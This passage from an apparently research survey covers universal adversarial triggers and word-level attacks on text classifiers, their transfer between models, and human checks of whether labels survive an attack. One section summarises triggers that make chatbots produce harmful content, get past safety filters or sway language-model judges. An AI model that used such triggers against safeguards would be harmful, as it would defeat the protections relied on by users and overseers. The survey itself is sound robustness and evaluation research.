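| Entailment pairs | 89.76% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
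| Neutral pairs | 86.52% | 0.00% | 3.26% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.83% | 23.02% | 26.78% |

The natural triggers were somewhat less effective on reviews and almost as effective on inference. The table also shows that one-word triggers were much less effective than eight-word triggers on contradiction pairs.

NUTS triggers look more natural than older triggers but less natural than real text. The NUTS trigger for positive reviews, for example, was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". When Song and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a text looked natural, 44% of the answers were yes for NUTS, 23% for the older triggers and 83% for real text.

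A readable trigger also carries more meaning, so it is more likely to make the gold label wrong. For neutral pairs, NUTS produced "the man drowned in hospital and died in". If the premise describes a man playing football, a hypothesis that starts this way may contradict it. Adding the meaningless "zoning tapping fiennes" would not create that contradiction.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* keeps the search of Wallace and colleagues but adds two fluency filters. The first accepts only three-word sequences that fit a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective and noun. The second adds GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, to the quantity the search optimises. The method lowered an SST classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to about 4%.

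One of the resulting triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The phrase is grammatical English, but it is also a negative review, so a classifier may be right to change its label when the phrase is added before a positive review. Adding "bad bad bad" before the reviews, without any search, lowered accuracy to 38%, and random search with the same filters lowered it to 9%. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is flawed or that using the gradient helps.

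The same project trained a classifier on texts with triggers to try to make it more robust. On negative reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49%. But if the triggers are phrases like "wondrously radiant vitality", this training partly teaches the classifier to ignore words that a human reader would consider when judging the review.

### Searching without any task data

The original search needs real inputs, about 900 for SST and 9,000 for SNLI, the inference corpus of Bowman and colleagues. For attackers who have a model but not its data, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, create substitute inputs from the model itself. They start with a row of "the"s and use gradients to replace the words until the model gives one label a very high probability. For the positive label, one result began "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". They call these texts class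 impressions and run the usual trigger search on a few hundred of them.

Triggers found using class impressions as a substitute for real data worked almost as well as triggers found using real data. On negative reviews, a trigger from real data lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 7.9%, and one from class impressions lowered it to 8.1%. On positive reviews, both lowered accuracy to 9.6%. For entailment pairs, both searches found the same trigger, "nobody".

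The sentiment triggers may change the reviews' correct labels, though. Singla and colleagues write that they excluded sentiment words, yet their trigger for positive reviews is "useless endurance useless". The comparison between the two searches is still fair, because the trigger from real data also contains "useless". But the 9.6% result isn't comparable to the 29.1% that Wallace and colleagues reached with "zoning tapping fiennes", which contains no sentiment words.

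Three-word triggers had a smaller effect on a paraphrase task, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy fell from 95% to 45% on paraphrases and from 80.9% to 61.6% on other pairs. The method removes the need for data, but it still needs white-box access to compute gradients, so it can't run directly on a commercial service that returns only scores.

### A perturbation that isn't text

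Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, came closer to the faint image patterns that started this line of work. They add one small vector, δ, to the embedding of every token in every input:

maximise (1/N) Σ l(xᵢ + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The sum runs over N inputs, l is the loss against the gold label, and xᵢ + δ is input i with every token shifted by δ. Limiting the length of δ to ε keeps each token near its original position. The search follows the gradient and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

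The model was BERT, tuned separately for each task. On film-review sentiment its accuracy was 92.9% without a perturbation.

| Limit ε | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the best δ found | 89.2% | 82.3% | 70.4% | 58.5% |
| Accuracy with a random vector of that length | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 93.1% |

The random vectors had no effect, so the direction of δ matters more than its size. At the largest limit, the tokens still kept about 84% of their five nearest neighbours on average.

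Searches are hard to compare because they can miss better solutions. As a baseline, Gao and Oates also gave every vocabulary item its own vector. The best set of vectors must work at least as well for the attacker as the best single vector, because all the vectors could be the same. But the search left accuracy at 60.8%, slightly higher than the single vector did, so it must have missed better solutions.

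An outsider can't use δ because users submit words, not embeddings. To get adversarial texts, Gao and Oates moved each token's embedding by δ, looked up the nearest real token, and made one such replacement per input. The replacement differs from text to text, so the examples are no longer universal. Some of these replacements also change the correct answer. On a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the method changed "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed", and BERT's prediction changed from acceptable to unacceptable, which was correct in both cases. The vector is better suited to studying the model than to building test items.

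### Why one trigger works on so many inputs

The averaged gradient partly explains why one trigger can work on many inputs. If the gradients for different inputs pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel out, and no single word would help much. A strong trigger exists only if many inputs share a direction that lowers the loss. Gao and Oates's δ is evidence of such a direction in BERT. It is harder to explain where the shared direction comes from.

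For natural language inference, much of it comes from the training data. The people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses used some words mostly for one label. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the association between a word and a label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose 1% of hypotheses contain a word and a third of all pairs are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.33% of pairs. If they occur together in 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

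Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI by PMI, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. A model that has learned this association can predict "contradiction" when the word appears, regardless of the premise. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier labeled 67% of SNLI examples correctly from the hypothesis alone, so a model can learn a lot without comparing the two sentences.

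As a direct test, Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and put the high-PMI words "no", "tv" and "naked" in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, respectively. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* also reports trying random words and keeping the one with the best loss, "sisters", which reduced entailment accuracy from 91% to 0.6%. On this dataset, the gradient search is quick, but a word count or a few random trials would also find effective triggers.

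Wallace and colleagues suspect that another bias makes contradiction pairs harder to attack. Inference models tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't add words that match every premise, so it can't use this bias to turn contradictions into entailments.

Dataset bias explains less of the attacks' success on other tasks. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (Xu, Broda and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on a classifier that flags unfair clauses in terms of service. Eight words chosen by a version of PMI that gives more weight to common words lowered the classifier's accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to about 60%, while eight tokens from a gradient search lowered it to as little as 13%.

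The gap was even wider on reading comprehension, where the model picks an answer out of a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues tried to make a model answer "new york" to every question that starts with "where". Adding only "new york" to the paragraph worked on 16.9% of the questions. Surrounding it with high-PMI words raised that to 19.9%, and the searched trigger reached 46.7%. Part of the remaining effect seems to come from a shortcut in which the model selects any phrase of the right type. When the researchers cut each question down to the word "where", the trigger worked every time.

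Subhash and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why triggers work on models that generate text: a trigger, though it looks like gibberish, lies in the same region of the model's internal space as the text it was optimised to produce. The model would then continue as if it had read a meaningful passage on that subject.

To test this, they took a published trigger that makes GPT-2 write offensive text and compared GPT-2's final-layer representations of it with those of several groups of sentences. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the trigger was closest to offensive sentences, including ones that weren't used in the search. This held when they kept as few as 3 dimensions and as many as 250.

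Two other triggers, one for the flat-earth theory and one against vaccination, lay close to sentences on their subject, including ones that took the opposite view. GPT-2 sometimes generated text in favour of vaccination after the anti-vaccination trigger. The region therefore seems to capture the topic better than the opinion.

This evidence is preliminary. Subhash and colleagues acknowledge that reducing dimensions can distort distances. Closeness also doesn't show that the position causes the output. They tested the idea only on text generation, so it doesn't yet explain why sentiment or inference classifiers fail. Shared biases in the data are a better-supported explanation for those failures.

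### Transfer between models

If a trigger exploits a bias in the data, it should also work on other models trained on the same data. The trigger "nobody" does work on a model that wasn't used to find it. Singla and colleagues' sentiment triggers also transferred, lowering a second model's accuracy from about 86% to between 32% and 35%.

A trigger transfers less well when it depends on details of one model. The "new york" trigger worked on 46.7% of "where" questions for the model used in the search, but on only 5.9% for a version with different embeddings. Wallace and colleagues repeated the search using two copies of the original model, trained from different random starting points. The new trigger did slightly worse on the original model, at 42.9%, but reached 30.7% on the version with different embeddings. Deleting some of the trigger's tokens raised the latter figure to 51.3%, which suggests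 that those tokens were fitted to quirks of the original model.

Song and colleagues tested transfer between an LSTM and BERT and between two sets of film reviews. The figures are percentage-point drops in accuracy.

| Trigger made on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.9 | 51.2 |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| SST | IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| IMDB | SST | 33.7 | 30.1 |

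All eight drops are substantial, but they vary by a factor of almost four. Testing a model with borrowed triggers can show that it is vulnerable, but if the triggers fail, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because a search on the model itself might still succeed.

### Instruction-following models

For language models that follow instructions, "universal" can mean that one text works on many requests to the same model or that it works on many models. Subhash and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that did both, making several commercial chatbots produce harmful content.

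Later evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found that transfer between them was inconsistent. Models trained on human preferences between answers were extremely hard to attack, even when the search ran on the model itself. Models trained only on example answers refused many unsafe requests but gave way easily to triggers. Most triggers found on those models also worked on unsafe requests of kinds the search had not covered. (Such results also depend on somebody judging which replies count as harmful.)

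More recent work looks at models that make decisions inside larger systems. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) lists studies in which a single text raised the scores given by a language-model judge, got past a safety filter, or made a routing system send every query to its most powerful model. The paper itself attacks Jev, one of the systems tested in *DecisionRobust*. Jev answers a developer's question by giving a probability for each permitted option.

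Common prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the content, changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests. Short texts found by an automated search, one per dataset, changed the answer on 43% of documents that the search had not used. A text found on one task also changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets with different questions, a kind of transfer that can't arise with a classifier that performs a single task.

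A separate search for each document succeeded on only 58 of 180 documents (32%), and the shared text did better on six of the twelve datasets. Given the inequality between input-specific and universal attacks, either the separate searches stopped too early or their documents were harder. Liu and colleagues barred words that name the subject of the question, and they rely on this rule, rather than a human check, to argue that the correct answers stayed the same.

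### What reuse saves and what it gives up

The clearest advantage of a trigger is that, once found, it takes far fewer queries to use. At its 2020 query rate, TextFooler needs about 1.1 million queries to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while testing a finished trigger on them takes 1,000. People who don't have access to the model's gradients, or don't know how to run the search, can also use a finished trigger.

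Short triggers usually succeed on a smaller share of inputs than input-specific attacks do. "Zoning tapping fiennes" left an LSTM with 29.1% accuracy, while TextFooler left a BERT classifier with 11.5%. This comparison is rough because the models and reviews were different. A longer trigger narrows the gap, with ten words leaving 13% accuracy, but is easier to see.

Xu, Broda and colleagues measured how easily people notice triggers by asking 19 participants to find the altered sentence among four from terms of service. Triggers with word fragments or special symbols were the easiest to find, with detection rates above 90%. Leaving such tokens out made triggers harder to spot and only slightly less effective. Longer triggers were generally easier to find. Visibility matters less for terms of service, though, because most people accept them without reading them.

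A defender who has seen a trigger can block that exact string, but this doesn't work against an attack that changes each text differently. Triggers also make a test narrower, because a thousand reviews that begin with the same three words all test the same weakness, while a thousand TextFooler outputs can expose many.

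## How often people find that the label no longer holds

Apart from the checked figures in *DecisionRobust*, the success rates reported so far depend on the assumption that the gold label survived the attack. Several research groups have tested this assumption by showing altered texts to people, with widely varying results. In one study, readers confirmed the original label for 93% of the film reviews that TextFooler had altered, and in another for 41%.

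### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers. The texts were film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and service reviews from Yelp. Each of the 378 participants labeled ten texts of up to 50 words, five of them successful adversarial examples and five unaltered reviews. They saw one text at a time and had to choose "positive" or "negative". Later in the questionnaire, they compared altered texts with the originals and rated how well the altered texts kept the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

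| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | – |

PSO is the particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and IGA is another genetic algorithm. PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, take substitutes from a masked language model.

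The source of the substitutes seems to matter more than the search method. FGA and PSO both evolve a population of texts, but FGA takes substitutes from an embedding adjusted for synonyms and PSO takes them from HowNet, and their rates are about 20 points apart. IGA and TextFooler use the same kind of embedding as FGA and did about as well. The three attacks based on masked language models all did worse, which fits the tendency of those models to suggest antonyms. In tests by Yoo and colleagues, HowNet gave far higher attack success rates than the embedding, but part of that gain probably came from changed labels.

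Small differences in the table mean little. IGA's rate comes from only 88 answers, so its margin of error is about seven points. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that none of the top four attacks differed significantly from the unaltered reviews, while the other five did.

It would be wrong to conclude that the attacks changed 28% of the labels. Readers also disagreed with the gold label on 11% of the reviews that nobody had altered, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points of disagreement. To turn that into a share of invalid examples, we have to guess what the damaged texts looked like. Let v be the share of adversarial texts whose original label is still correct, and assume that readers choose a correct label 88.78% of the time. If all the other texts clearly switched sentiment, readers would give those the old label only by mistake, 11.22% of the time:

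0.7186 = 0.8878 × v + 0.1122 × (1 − v)

This gives v = 78%. But if the other texts became so muddled that readers had to guess, they would choose the old label half the time, and replacing 0.1122 with 0.5 gives v = 56%. Because the questionnaire had no option for "neither" or "can't tell", the same answers are compatible with either 22% or 44% invalid examples.

Either 57% or 14% of the BAE and CLARE examples are valid, depending on which of the two assumptions is used. The participants' other ratings support the higher figure. They found texts from these two attacks slightly clearer than the average adversarial text, but gave them the lowest scores for preserving the original meaning. This suggests that many of the texts were readable but had a new meaning.

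Poor English does not explain the disagreement, since native speakers chose the original label 70.7% of the time and people with limited English 72.4%. The share of replaced words made no measurable difference either. This matters because the researchers balanced their sample across different shares, up to 40%, instead of using the mix the attacks normally produce.

Before this study, there was little evidence that labels still held after an attack. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the papers that introduced the attacks used two human evaluators for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack, BAE and PSO, and none for FGA or IGA.

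### People as attackers

If algorithms change a review's correct label because they don't understand the text, people should change it less often. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They asked 43 crowd workers to alter 170 IMDB reviews so that a classifier built on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, would misclassify them. The workers could only replace words, and they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Their screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed its new confidence after every change.

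The workers changed the classifier's answer on 48.8% of the reviews. In a practice round without the rules about meaning and grammar, they had managed 86%. A second group of crowd workers then rated the sentiment of each altered review from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 ratings per text. By these ratings, only 58% of the successful human-written examples had kept their sentiment, even though the workers had explicit instructions to preserve the meaning. The figure was 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for both BAE and the particle swarm. So the workers changed the classifier's answer without changing the sentiment on roughly 28% of the reviews (58% of 48.8%).

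People needed far fewer queries than the automated attacks. They used an average of 10.9 when they succeeded and kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for the particle swarm. These figures exclude the queries used to produce the highlighting and the workers' time, which averaged 111 minutes for four reviews.

A likely reason for the low 58% is that the workers watched the classifier's confidence move and kept editing until its answer changed. That process rewards changing the sentiment, whether a person or a search algorithm makes the edits.

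### Why the rates differ so much

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) report the lowest share of sentiment texts that kept their label. Their collection, *TCAB*, contains 1.5 million successful attacks on three classifiers, drawn from three sentiment datasets and three datasets of abusive comments. Five crowd workers rated the sentiment or toxicity of each text in a sample of 5,581 from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their label, but the rate was about 81% on each abuse dataset and only 48% to 52% on the sentiment datasets.

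Four attacks appear in all three studies. The table shows how often readers confirmed the original sentiment.

| Attack | Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews | Mozes and colleagues, IMDB | Asthana and colleagues, IMDB | Asthana and colleagues, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86% | 93% | 41% | 43% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84% | 86% | 57% | 48% |
| Particle swarm | 64% | 82% | 49% | 52% |
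| BAE | 55% | 82% | 45% | 31% |

Results conflict on whether TextFooler is the safest or the least safe of these attacks on IMDB, partly because each group treated texts that seemed neutral differently. Asthana and colleagues counted a median of exactly 3 as a lost label when the original was positive or negative. Mozes and colleagues left out the 80 texts with an average of exactly 3, and Dyrmishi and colleagues gave readers no neutral option.

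The same set of texts can produce quite different rates, depending on how neutral texts are counted. Suppose an attack alters ten positive reviews, and readers find six of the results positive, three neutral and one negative. Under the rule of Asthana and colleagues, 60% kept their label. Leaving out the neutral texts, as Mozes and colleagues did, gives six out of seven, or 86%. If readers have to choose positive or negative and split evenly on the neutral texts, the rate is 75%.

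Asthana and colleagues also report no ratings of unaltered texts, so readers can't subtract the disagreement that existed before the attacks, which may have been large. DeepWordBug, one of the attacks in the collection, only makes small spelling changes, such as turning "amateurish" into "aateurish". Such typos hardly ever reverse a review's sentiment, yet only 58% of DeepWordBug's SST-2 texts kept their label. SST-2 includes many short phrases from film reviews, and workers may have found some neutral, or disagreed with the gold label, regardless of the typos.

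Asthana and colleagues acknowledge, though, that many of the attacks in the collection change the true label. For example, IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly switched to positive.

A label is also more likely to hold when the text is long or redundant. An IMDB review has 231 words on average, so changing one adjective leaves a lot of other evidence about the writer's opinion. This may be why labels held more often in the study by Mozes and colleagues than in the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who used texts of up to 50 words. Abusive comments are often redundant too. One attack changed "moron" to "moon" in a comment that went on to call its readers fools with small brains or none, so it was still plainly abusive.

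The choice of annotators and instructions also makes a difference. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, checked attacks on a classifier of financial news. Three of the researchers judged whether each altered text would have a good, bad or neutral effect on the share price, without knowing which method had produced it, and took a majority vote. The label held for 59% of the examples from a paraphrasing model that the group had trained to fool the classifier, and for 50% of those from a competing attack that replaces, adds and deletes words.

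These labels can depend on small differences in wording. In one successful attack, the paraphraser changed "net sales decreased" to "net sales were limited", while the figures still showed a fall from 59.9 to 49.8 million euros, and the classifier switched from negative to neutral. A reader who looks at the figures would keep the negative label, but one who goes by the wording might not. The check also covered only 41 original texts, so the nine-point difference between the two methods is weak evidence that one is safer. Roth and colleagues point out that there is no standard procedure for such checks and conclude that comparisons are fair only within a study that treats every attack the same way.

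Newer attacks still have this problem. In *LBA*, GPT-4o's answers matched the original labels for only 61% to 66% of the film reviews altered by five recent attacks, compared with 91.5% of the original reviews. But GPT-4o is itself a language model and may have made some of the same mistakes as the classifier under attack.

### The same label or the same meaning

In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which reverses the phrase's meaning. Readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, 1.0, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. A check that the meaning was preserved would reject this example, even though it is a confirmed failure of the model.

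Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a much harsher verdict in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* by asking workers about meaning. They collected single-word replacements from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, workers saw 100 word pairs without context and another 100 inside a short fragment of text. They rated their agreement that the replacement preserves the meaning from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The table shows how many pairs averaged above 5.

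| Attack | Words alone | Words in context |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 0% | 3% |

WordNet's synonyms did worse in context, probably because many of them fit a different sense of the original word.

From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody counted this on whole texts. They call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and they calculate:

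P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

In this formula, q is the share of valid replacements, p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, and the sum runs over all values of i. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. Weighting these chances by how often TextFooler changes each number of words gives an estimate that about 4% of its successes are valid.

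The formula assumes that replacements are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They argue that the true figure is probably lower, partly because readers are less forgiving when a sentence contains several changes. They may be right about meaning, but the estimate is weak evidence about labels. In AG News, one of their two datasets, items are labelled only as world affairs, sport, business or technology. If "striker" becomes "goalkeeper" in a football report, the meaning changes but the correct label is still "sport". For the same attack, TextFooler, readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues confirmed 86% of the labels.

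Ratings of meaning also depend on how the question is worded. In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a note giving this pair as an example of changed meaning. They suspect that readers who compare two long documents overlook small changes, which would make the attacks seem to preserve meaning better than they do.

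In fact-checking, a change of meaning usually does endanger the label, because a single wrong detail can make a true claim false. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes one team's entry in a competition to attack classifiers of misinformation and related content. Judges decided that only 11% of the team's examples preserved the meaning. In one, "Teck was a professional athlete" had become "Teck was a professional maid". The team read a sample themselves and found that about half contained false information and another 10% failed for other reasons. That would leave about 40% acceptable, nearly four times the judges' figure. The examples averaged six sentences, and the judges assessed each example as a whole, so one bad replacement could make an otherwise faithful text fail.

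Answers to other questions can't be used to check labels. The annotation guidelines in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) ask linguists which of two altered texts preserves the meaning better. This ranks two attacks, but both texts may be invalid. The guidelines also warn annotators to judge meaning separately from naturalness, because replacing "destroy" with "save" can sound more natural than replacing it with "knock" but reverses the claim.

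*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a much better outcome for the attacks. Its 244 participants read a summary of an event and judged how realistic a statement about it was, and they rated altered statements as highly as the originals. But the classifier's task was to detect lies, and a statement can fit a summary whether or not its writer was lying. The result shows that the altered statements stayed close to the story, which is easier than keeping every detail.

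### Why successful attacks contain so many label errors

Human checkers see only the altered texts that changed the model's answer. A competent model changes its answer on most texts whose true label has changed, so the checked texts contain a higher share of label errors than a random sample of altered texts would.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 altered texts from inputs that a classifier originally got right. In 100 of them, the alteration has changed the true label. The classifier reads 95 of these correctly, so the attack program counts 95 successes. (In the other five, it sticks to the old label. These are real errors, but the program records them as failed attacks.)

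The number of confirmed failures depends on how many of the remaining 900 texts, whose labels still hold, the classifier gets wrong. If it gets 20% of them wrong, there are 180 confirmed failures and 275 apparent successes in total, of which 95, or 35%, are spurious. If a better classifier gets only 2% wrong, there are 18 confirmed failures, and the same 95 spurious successes make up 84% of the 113 apparent successes.

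| Errors on texts with a valid label | Confirmed failures | Apparent successes | Spurious share | Judgements per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 275 | 35% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 90 | 185 | 51% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 45 | 140 | 68% | 3.1 |
| 2% | 18 | 113 | 84% | 6.3 |

The last column assumes one judgement per apparent success and no mistakes by the checker. The attack is equally careless in every row, with 10% changed labels, so the rising cost comes entirely from the better model. In general:

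spurious share = c × r / (c × r + (1 − c) × f)

Here c is the share of altered texts whose true label has changed, r is the share of those that the model classifies correctly, and f is its error rate on the altered texts whose label still holds. As f approaches zero, the spurious share approaches 100%. In this example, a perfect model would have an apparent attack success rate of 10% and no confirmed failures.

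Unchecked success rates therefore make good and bad models look more similar than they are. The first classifier in the table makes ten times as many real errors as the last one (180 against 18), but its attack success rate is only 2.4 times as high (27.5% against 11.3%).

The example also keeps c fixed, which probably makes the attacks look better than they are. A search stops when the model's answer changes. Against a better model, it must try more alterations before stopping, so it has more chances to find one that changes the true label.

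The study by Mozes and colleagues contains real evidence of this selection, because the raters also judged failed attempts.

| Attacker | Kept sentiment, failed attempts | Kept sentiment, successes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 58% |
| Genetic attack | 98% | 86% |
| BAE | 97% | 82% |

Heavier editing doesn't seem to be the reason. Among the texts that kept their sentiment, failed attempts had more replaced words than successes, with 9.6% against 4.0% for BAE and 14.0% against 6.9% for the genetic attack. (TextFooler failed only once and the particle swarm never did, so neither allows a comparison.)

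Roth and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained their paraphraser. Before training, all of its successful examples kept their label, but it succeeded only about an eighth as often as after it. The training rewarded the paraphraser for lowering the classifier's confidence in the original label, and the share of successes with a valid label fell to 59%, even though the reward dropped to zero whenever an automatic check found a likely contradiction with the original. The trained version would still produce over four times as many valid examples (8 × 0.59 ≈ 4.7), but people would have to remove many invalid ones. The comparison slightly favors the untrained version, because it succeeded on only 18 of the 41 originals, and these may have been the easiest to attack without changing the label.

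The argument may also help explain the worst result in any of these studies. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes another entry in the misinformation competition. Judges found that 7% of the team's examples preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Of the judged examples, 96% came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a classifier should make fewer real errors, so a larger share of the successful attacks on it should be spurious. But the attack method may also be responsible, because it deleted words and took substitutes from a masked language model. Too few of the judged examples came from attacks on ordinary classifiers to separate the two causes.

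## Running a human label check and working out its price

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) documents one of the most detailed label checks, which was used to build the AdvGLUE collection. AdvGLUE covers five tasks, including film-review sentiment (SST-2) and natural language inference (MNLI), and some tests of newer language models reuse it. The paper reports rejections and pay in enough detail to estimate the cost of a checked example.

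### The procedure

The attacks ran against three targets: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Two automatic filters then removed some of the examples before anyone read them. The transfer filter kept only examples that fooled all three targets. The fidelity filter dropped word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed, a limit that a single replacement exceeds in a text of six words or fewer. For paraphrase attacks, the fidelity filter kept the versions that an automatic score rated closest to the original.

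People checked the remaining examples in five steps:

1. **Qualify the workers.** For each task, 100 crowd workers labelled 20 unaltered items and saw the correct answer after each one. Those with at least 17 right (85%) could continue, which was 70 workers for sentiment and 33 for MNLI.
2. **Hand out batches.** Each batch held ten altered examples, all from the same attack.
3. **Collect five votes.** Five different workers chose a label for each example.
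4. **Require agreement.** At least four of the five had to choose the same label.
5. **Compare with the gold label.** The example stayed only if the label they agreed on was the original one.

(Examples made by adding distracting text skipped these steps, which matters for triggers.)

A 20-item test is so short that luck affects who passes. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of getting at least 17 right. When Wang and colleagues tested the qualified MNLI workers on 100 new unaltered items, the workers averaged 80.4% accuracy, below the pass mark.

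The workers labeled the altered text without comparing it with the original. Hiding the original is better for a label check, because a reader who has seen "riveting" will find it easier to read praise into "baffling". The drawback is that a rejection doesn't show whether the attack caused it or the gold label was already doubtful. Unaltered items provide a baseline. On the 100 new items, the majority vote matched the gold label for 95% of SST-2 items and 85% of MNLI items. The four-vote rule is stricter than a majority, so the check would probably reject at least 5% of SST-2 examples and 15% of MNLI examples even if the attacks did no harm.

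Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, used the opposite design for a Tibetan benchmark. To save labour, a program first discarded texts whose edit distance from the original was more than a tenth of the text's length. Three annotators then compared each remaining text with its original and scored how closely it matched in appearance and meaning, from 1 to 5. A text was kept only if all three gave it a 4 or 5. This suits a benchmark of changes that readers barely notice, but the annotators never state the correct label. A headline with an obvious misspelling could fail even though its topic is still clear.

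For inference, the wording of the question can also settle whether to treat two sentences as describing the same event, such as whether a boat that sank in the Atlantic is the same boat as one that sank in the Pacific. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) describes a check in which workers had to assume that both sentences describe the same event, as in the corpus of Bowman and colleagues. Three workers answered yes-or-no questions instead of choosing a label. If the sentences could not describe the same event, the label was contradiction. Otherwise it was neutral if the second sentence added information and entailment if it did not. The majority set the gold label, but a single worker could remove a pair by calling the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical.

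### How many votes to require

Some altered texts keep their label, some clearly reverse it, and others become so muddled that readers have to guess. The number of votes required affects each group differently. The table below assumes that readers vote independently, choosing the correct label 89.2% of the time on clear texts and picking between the two labels at random on muddled ones. The 89.2% figure is the average accuracy of the qualified SST-2 workers on unaltered items.

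| Votes needed for the original label | Label still correct: passes | Muddled: passes | Label reversed: passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 98.9% | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 56.5% | 3.1% | below 0.01% |

A simple majority of the five votes rejects nearly all reversed texts but accepts half of the muddled ones. Requiring four votes removes most of those muddled texts and discards about 8% of the valid examples. Requiring all five discards almost half of the valid examples, which is too many for most purposes. With three possible labels, as in MNLI, a muddled text passes the four-vote rule only 4.5% of the time.

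Real votes aren't independent. The majority matched the gold label on 95% of the unaltered SST-2 items, compared with the 98.9% expected if votes were independent. The mistakes cluster on particular items, and extra votes can't correct the majority label on an item that most readers find confusing.

Dropping ambiguous texts also limits the test to altered texts whose labels people agree on. A deployed classifier will also receive texts whose labels people disagree on, and those can't be scored fairly against a single gold label.

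### What agreement statistics add

Most of these studies report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over all texts. C is the share expected if the annotators chose labels at random, in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

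Suppose five people label ten reviews and use "positive" and "negative" equally often, so C is 0.5. They all agree on six reviews, split four to one on two others, and split three to two on the last two. Five people form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree on a unanimous review, six agree after a four-to-one split, and four agree after a three-to-two split. A is therefore (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.8, and kappa is 0.6.

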